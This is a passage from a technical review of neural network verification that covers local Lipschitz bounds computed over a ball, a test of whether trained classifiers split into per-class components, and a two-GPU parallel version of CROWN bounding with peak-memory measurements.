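Earlier versions of the method computed one constant for all possible inputs. The new one considers only inputs within a ball, which lets it narrow the range of possible ReLU slopes, and this never makes the bound worse. When the chain reaches layer i, the diagonal of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ gives the square of each neuron's Lipschitz constant. Multiplying that constant by the radius of the ball gives how far the neuron's input can move from its value at the centre. The ReLU's slope is 1 if the resulting range is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative.

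For instance, at the point (0, 0.9), the two weighted sums of the example are 0.9 and −0.9, and neither can change by more than 0.15 within a radius of 0.1. The first neuron therefore stays on and the second stays off, so the true local constant is √2, compared with 2 for the whole plane. Around (−0.9, 0), both neurons stay off and the constant is 0.

Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods. For very small balls, their bounds approach the norm of the network's derivative at the centre, which is the lowest possible value. Their method covers feed-forward networks and the L2 norm.

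### Which networks come apart by class

Any feed-forward network can be cut between layers. A classifier might also be divided into smaller networks, one for each class, which a verifier could examine independently. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained networks can be divided this way in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*.

For each class, they took a copy of the network that scores the class against all others. They then learned which half of its neurons or channels to remove, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. The reassembled classifier picks the class whose component gives the highest score. A network passes the test if it meets three conditions:

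- On the fifth of the inputs with the smallest margins, the reassembled classifier disagrees with the original on at most 10%.
- No two components have an overlap above 50%, where the overlap is the number of neurons they share divided by the number that at least one of them uses.
- Every component drops at least 30% of the network.

Only one of the four combinations of network and dataset passed. It was a small version of the language model BERT, trained to sort texts into the 14 classes of DBPedia-14, which had a disagreement of 5.2% and a largest overlap of 36%. The same architecture failed on AG News, which has four classes, with a disagreement of 21%. The image classifiers ResNet-34 and DeiT-small (a vision transformer) failed on CIFAR-10.

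The conditions conflict in most networks. A standard pruning method that removes individual weights kept the disagreement on DBPedia-14 below 1%, but its 14 components overlapped by 99.4%, so they were nearly identical. In the image classifiers, every setting that separated the components changed too many answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers store information about each class in separate neurons, while image networks spread it over shared ones. The evidence for that contrast is thin because the language tasks produced one success and one failure, and the two tasks also differ in subject and number of classes.

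Even when a network passes, the result proves nothing about the original. With a 5.2% disagreement near the decision boundary, a certificate for the components may not hold for the full network where robustness is in doubt. Lee and colleagues leave the connection to verification as future work. Formal verification would need a guaranteed bound on the difference between the two classifiers, such as the one that merging neurons provides by construction. ResNet-34's failure does not affect CoVeNN, because composing the layers on either side of a cut reproduces the original network exactly.

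### Spreading one network over several GPUs

Large networks are often trained on many GPUs, each holding a share of the parameters. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques used in this training to the library behind α,β-CROWN and tested them on two GPUs.

They rejected a third technique, pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU a consecutive group of layers. CROWN's backward passes run through many layers, so each pass would have to send full weight matrices between GPUs, which would cancel the benefit. CoVeNN can treat groups of layers separately because it stops each pass at a box, but this loosens its bounds.

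*Tensor parallelism* divides each layer between GPUs. Each GPU takes half the neurons of a hidden layer, with the weights that lead into and out of them, and computes their contribution to the bound. The GPUs then add their contributions. In the two-neuron example, the GPU holding h₁ would compute the upper line ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1, and the GPU holding h₂ would compute ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1. The sum is x₁ + 2, the same bound that CROWN computes on one GPU. For the network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, tensor parallelism reduced the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB.

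CROWN needs ranges for the inputs to each ReLU. From the second hidden layer onward, computing these ranges properly would require the GPUs to communicate at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin use interval arithmetic instead. The resulting bounds remain sound but loosen rapidly with depth. On a two-layer MNIST network, they matched the single-GPU bounds up to rounding, but on the six-layer network described earlier, the lower bounds were off by up to 792 and the upper bounds by up to 750. Bounds this loose cannot certify anything useful, so the technique suits only wide, shallow networks.

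The other technique, *fully sharded data parallelism*, divides only the storage of the weights. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix. Just before processing a layer, the GPUs exchange halves so that each has the full matrix, and afterwards they discard the half they received. Each GPU does the same arithmetic in the same order as a single GPU would, so the bounds match bit for bit. The change took about 100 lines of code, compared with 500 for tensor parallelism.

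This technique saves less memory because the coefficient matrices stay whole. For a network with L weight matrices of width n, on G GPUs, the approximate peak changes from

$$n^2\,(L + k) \qquad\text{to}\qquad n^2\left(\frac{L}{G} + 1 + k\right),$$

where k is again the number of coefficient matrices in use at once. For four layers and two GPUs, the formula predicts savings of 12% to 21%. The measured savings of about 34% were larger, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute to overheads that the formula omits. More GPUs would shrink only the term L/G. With four layers and k = 4, the predicted saving could never exceed 37.5%, however many GPUs shared the weights.

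The next table gives peak memory per GPU. The last three rows use α,β-CROWN's complete verification procedure, and the others use plain CROWN.

| Network | What the GPUs share | One GPU | Two GPUs, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 262,144 | Weights and coefficients | 26,826 MB | 13,513 MB |
| 4 layers of 4,096 | Weights | 3,800 MB | 2,527 MB |
| 4 layers of 8,192 | Weights | 14,759 MB | 9,782 MB |
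| 8 layers of 4,096 | Weights | 16,726 MB | 10,232 MB |
| 6 layers of 256, batches of 4,096 cases | Weights | 1,537 MB | 1,541 MB |
| Medium residual network, CIFAR-100 | Weights | 960 MB | 930 MB |
| Large residual network, CIFAR-100 | Weights | 4,611 MB | 4,642 MB |

For plain CROWN on wide networks, sharing the weights reduced memory use by 34% to 39%. The savings were negligible for networks with 1,024 or fewer neurons per layer, and they almost disappeared in complete verification. The large residual network has about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes, so halving the weights saved less memory than exchanging matrices added.

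In an early version of the experiment, two GPUs appeared to have a 27-fold advantage over one in complete verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced this to a difference in settings. Batches were enlarged automatically on the single GPU but not on the pair, so the two setups processed different amounts of work. The table reports runs with matched settings.

The next step is therefore to divide the slopes. Slopes for different cases do not depend on each other, so each GPU could take a share of the open cases without changing any bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin list both this and dividing the slope arrays directly as future work. Sharing out the cases would speed up the search on networks that already fit on one GPU, but it would not help with CoVeNN's larger networks if a single case fills the memory. Verifying those would require dividing the slopes and coefficient matrices of one case across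 GPUs, without falling back on intervals for the intermediate ranges.
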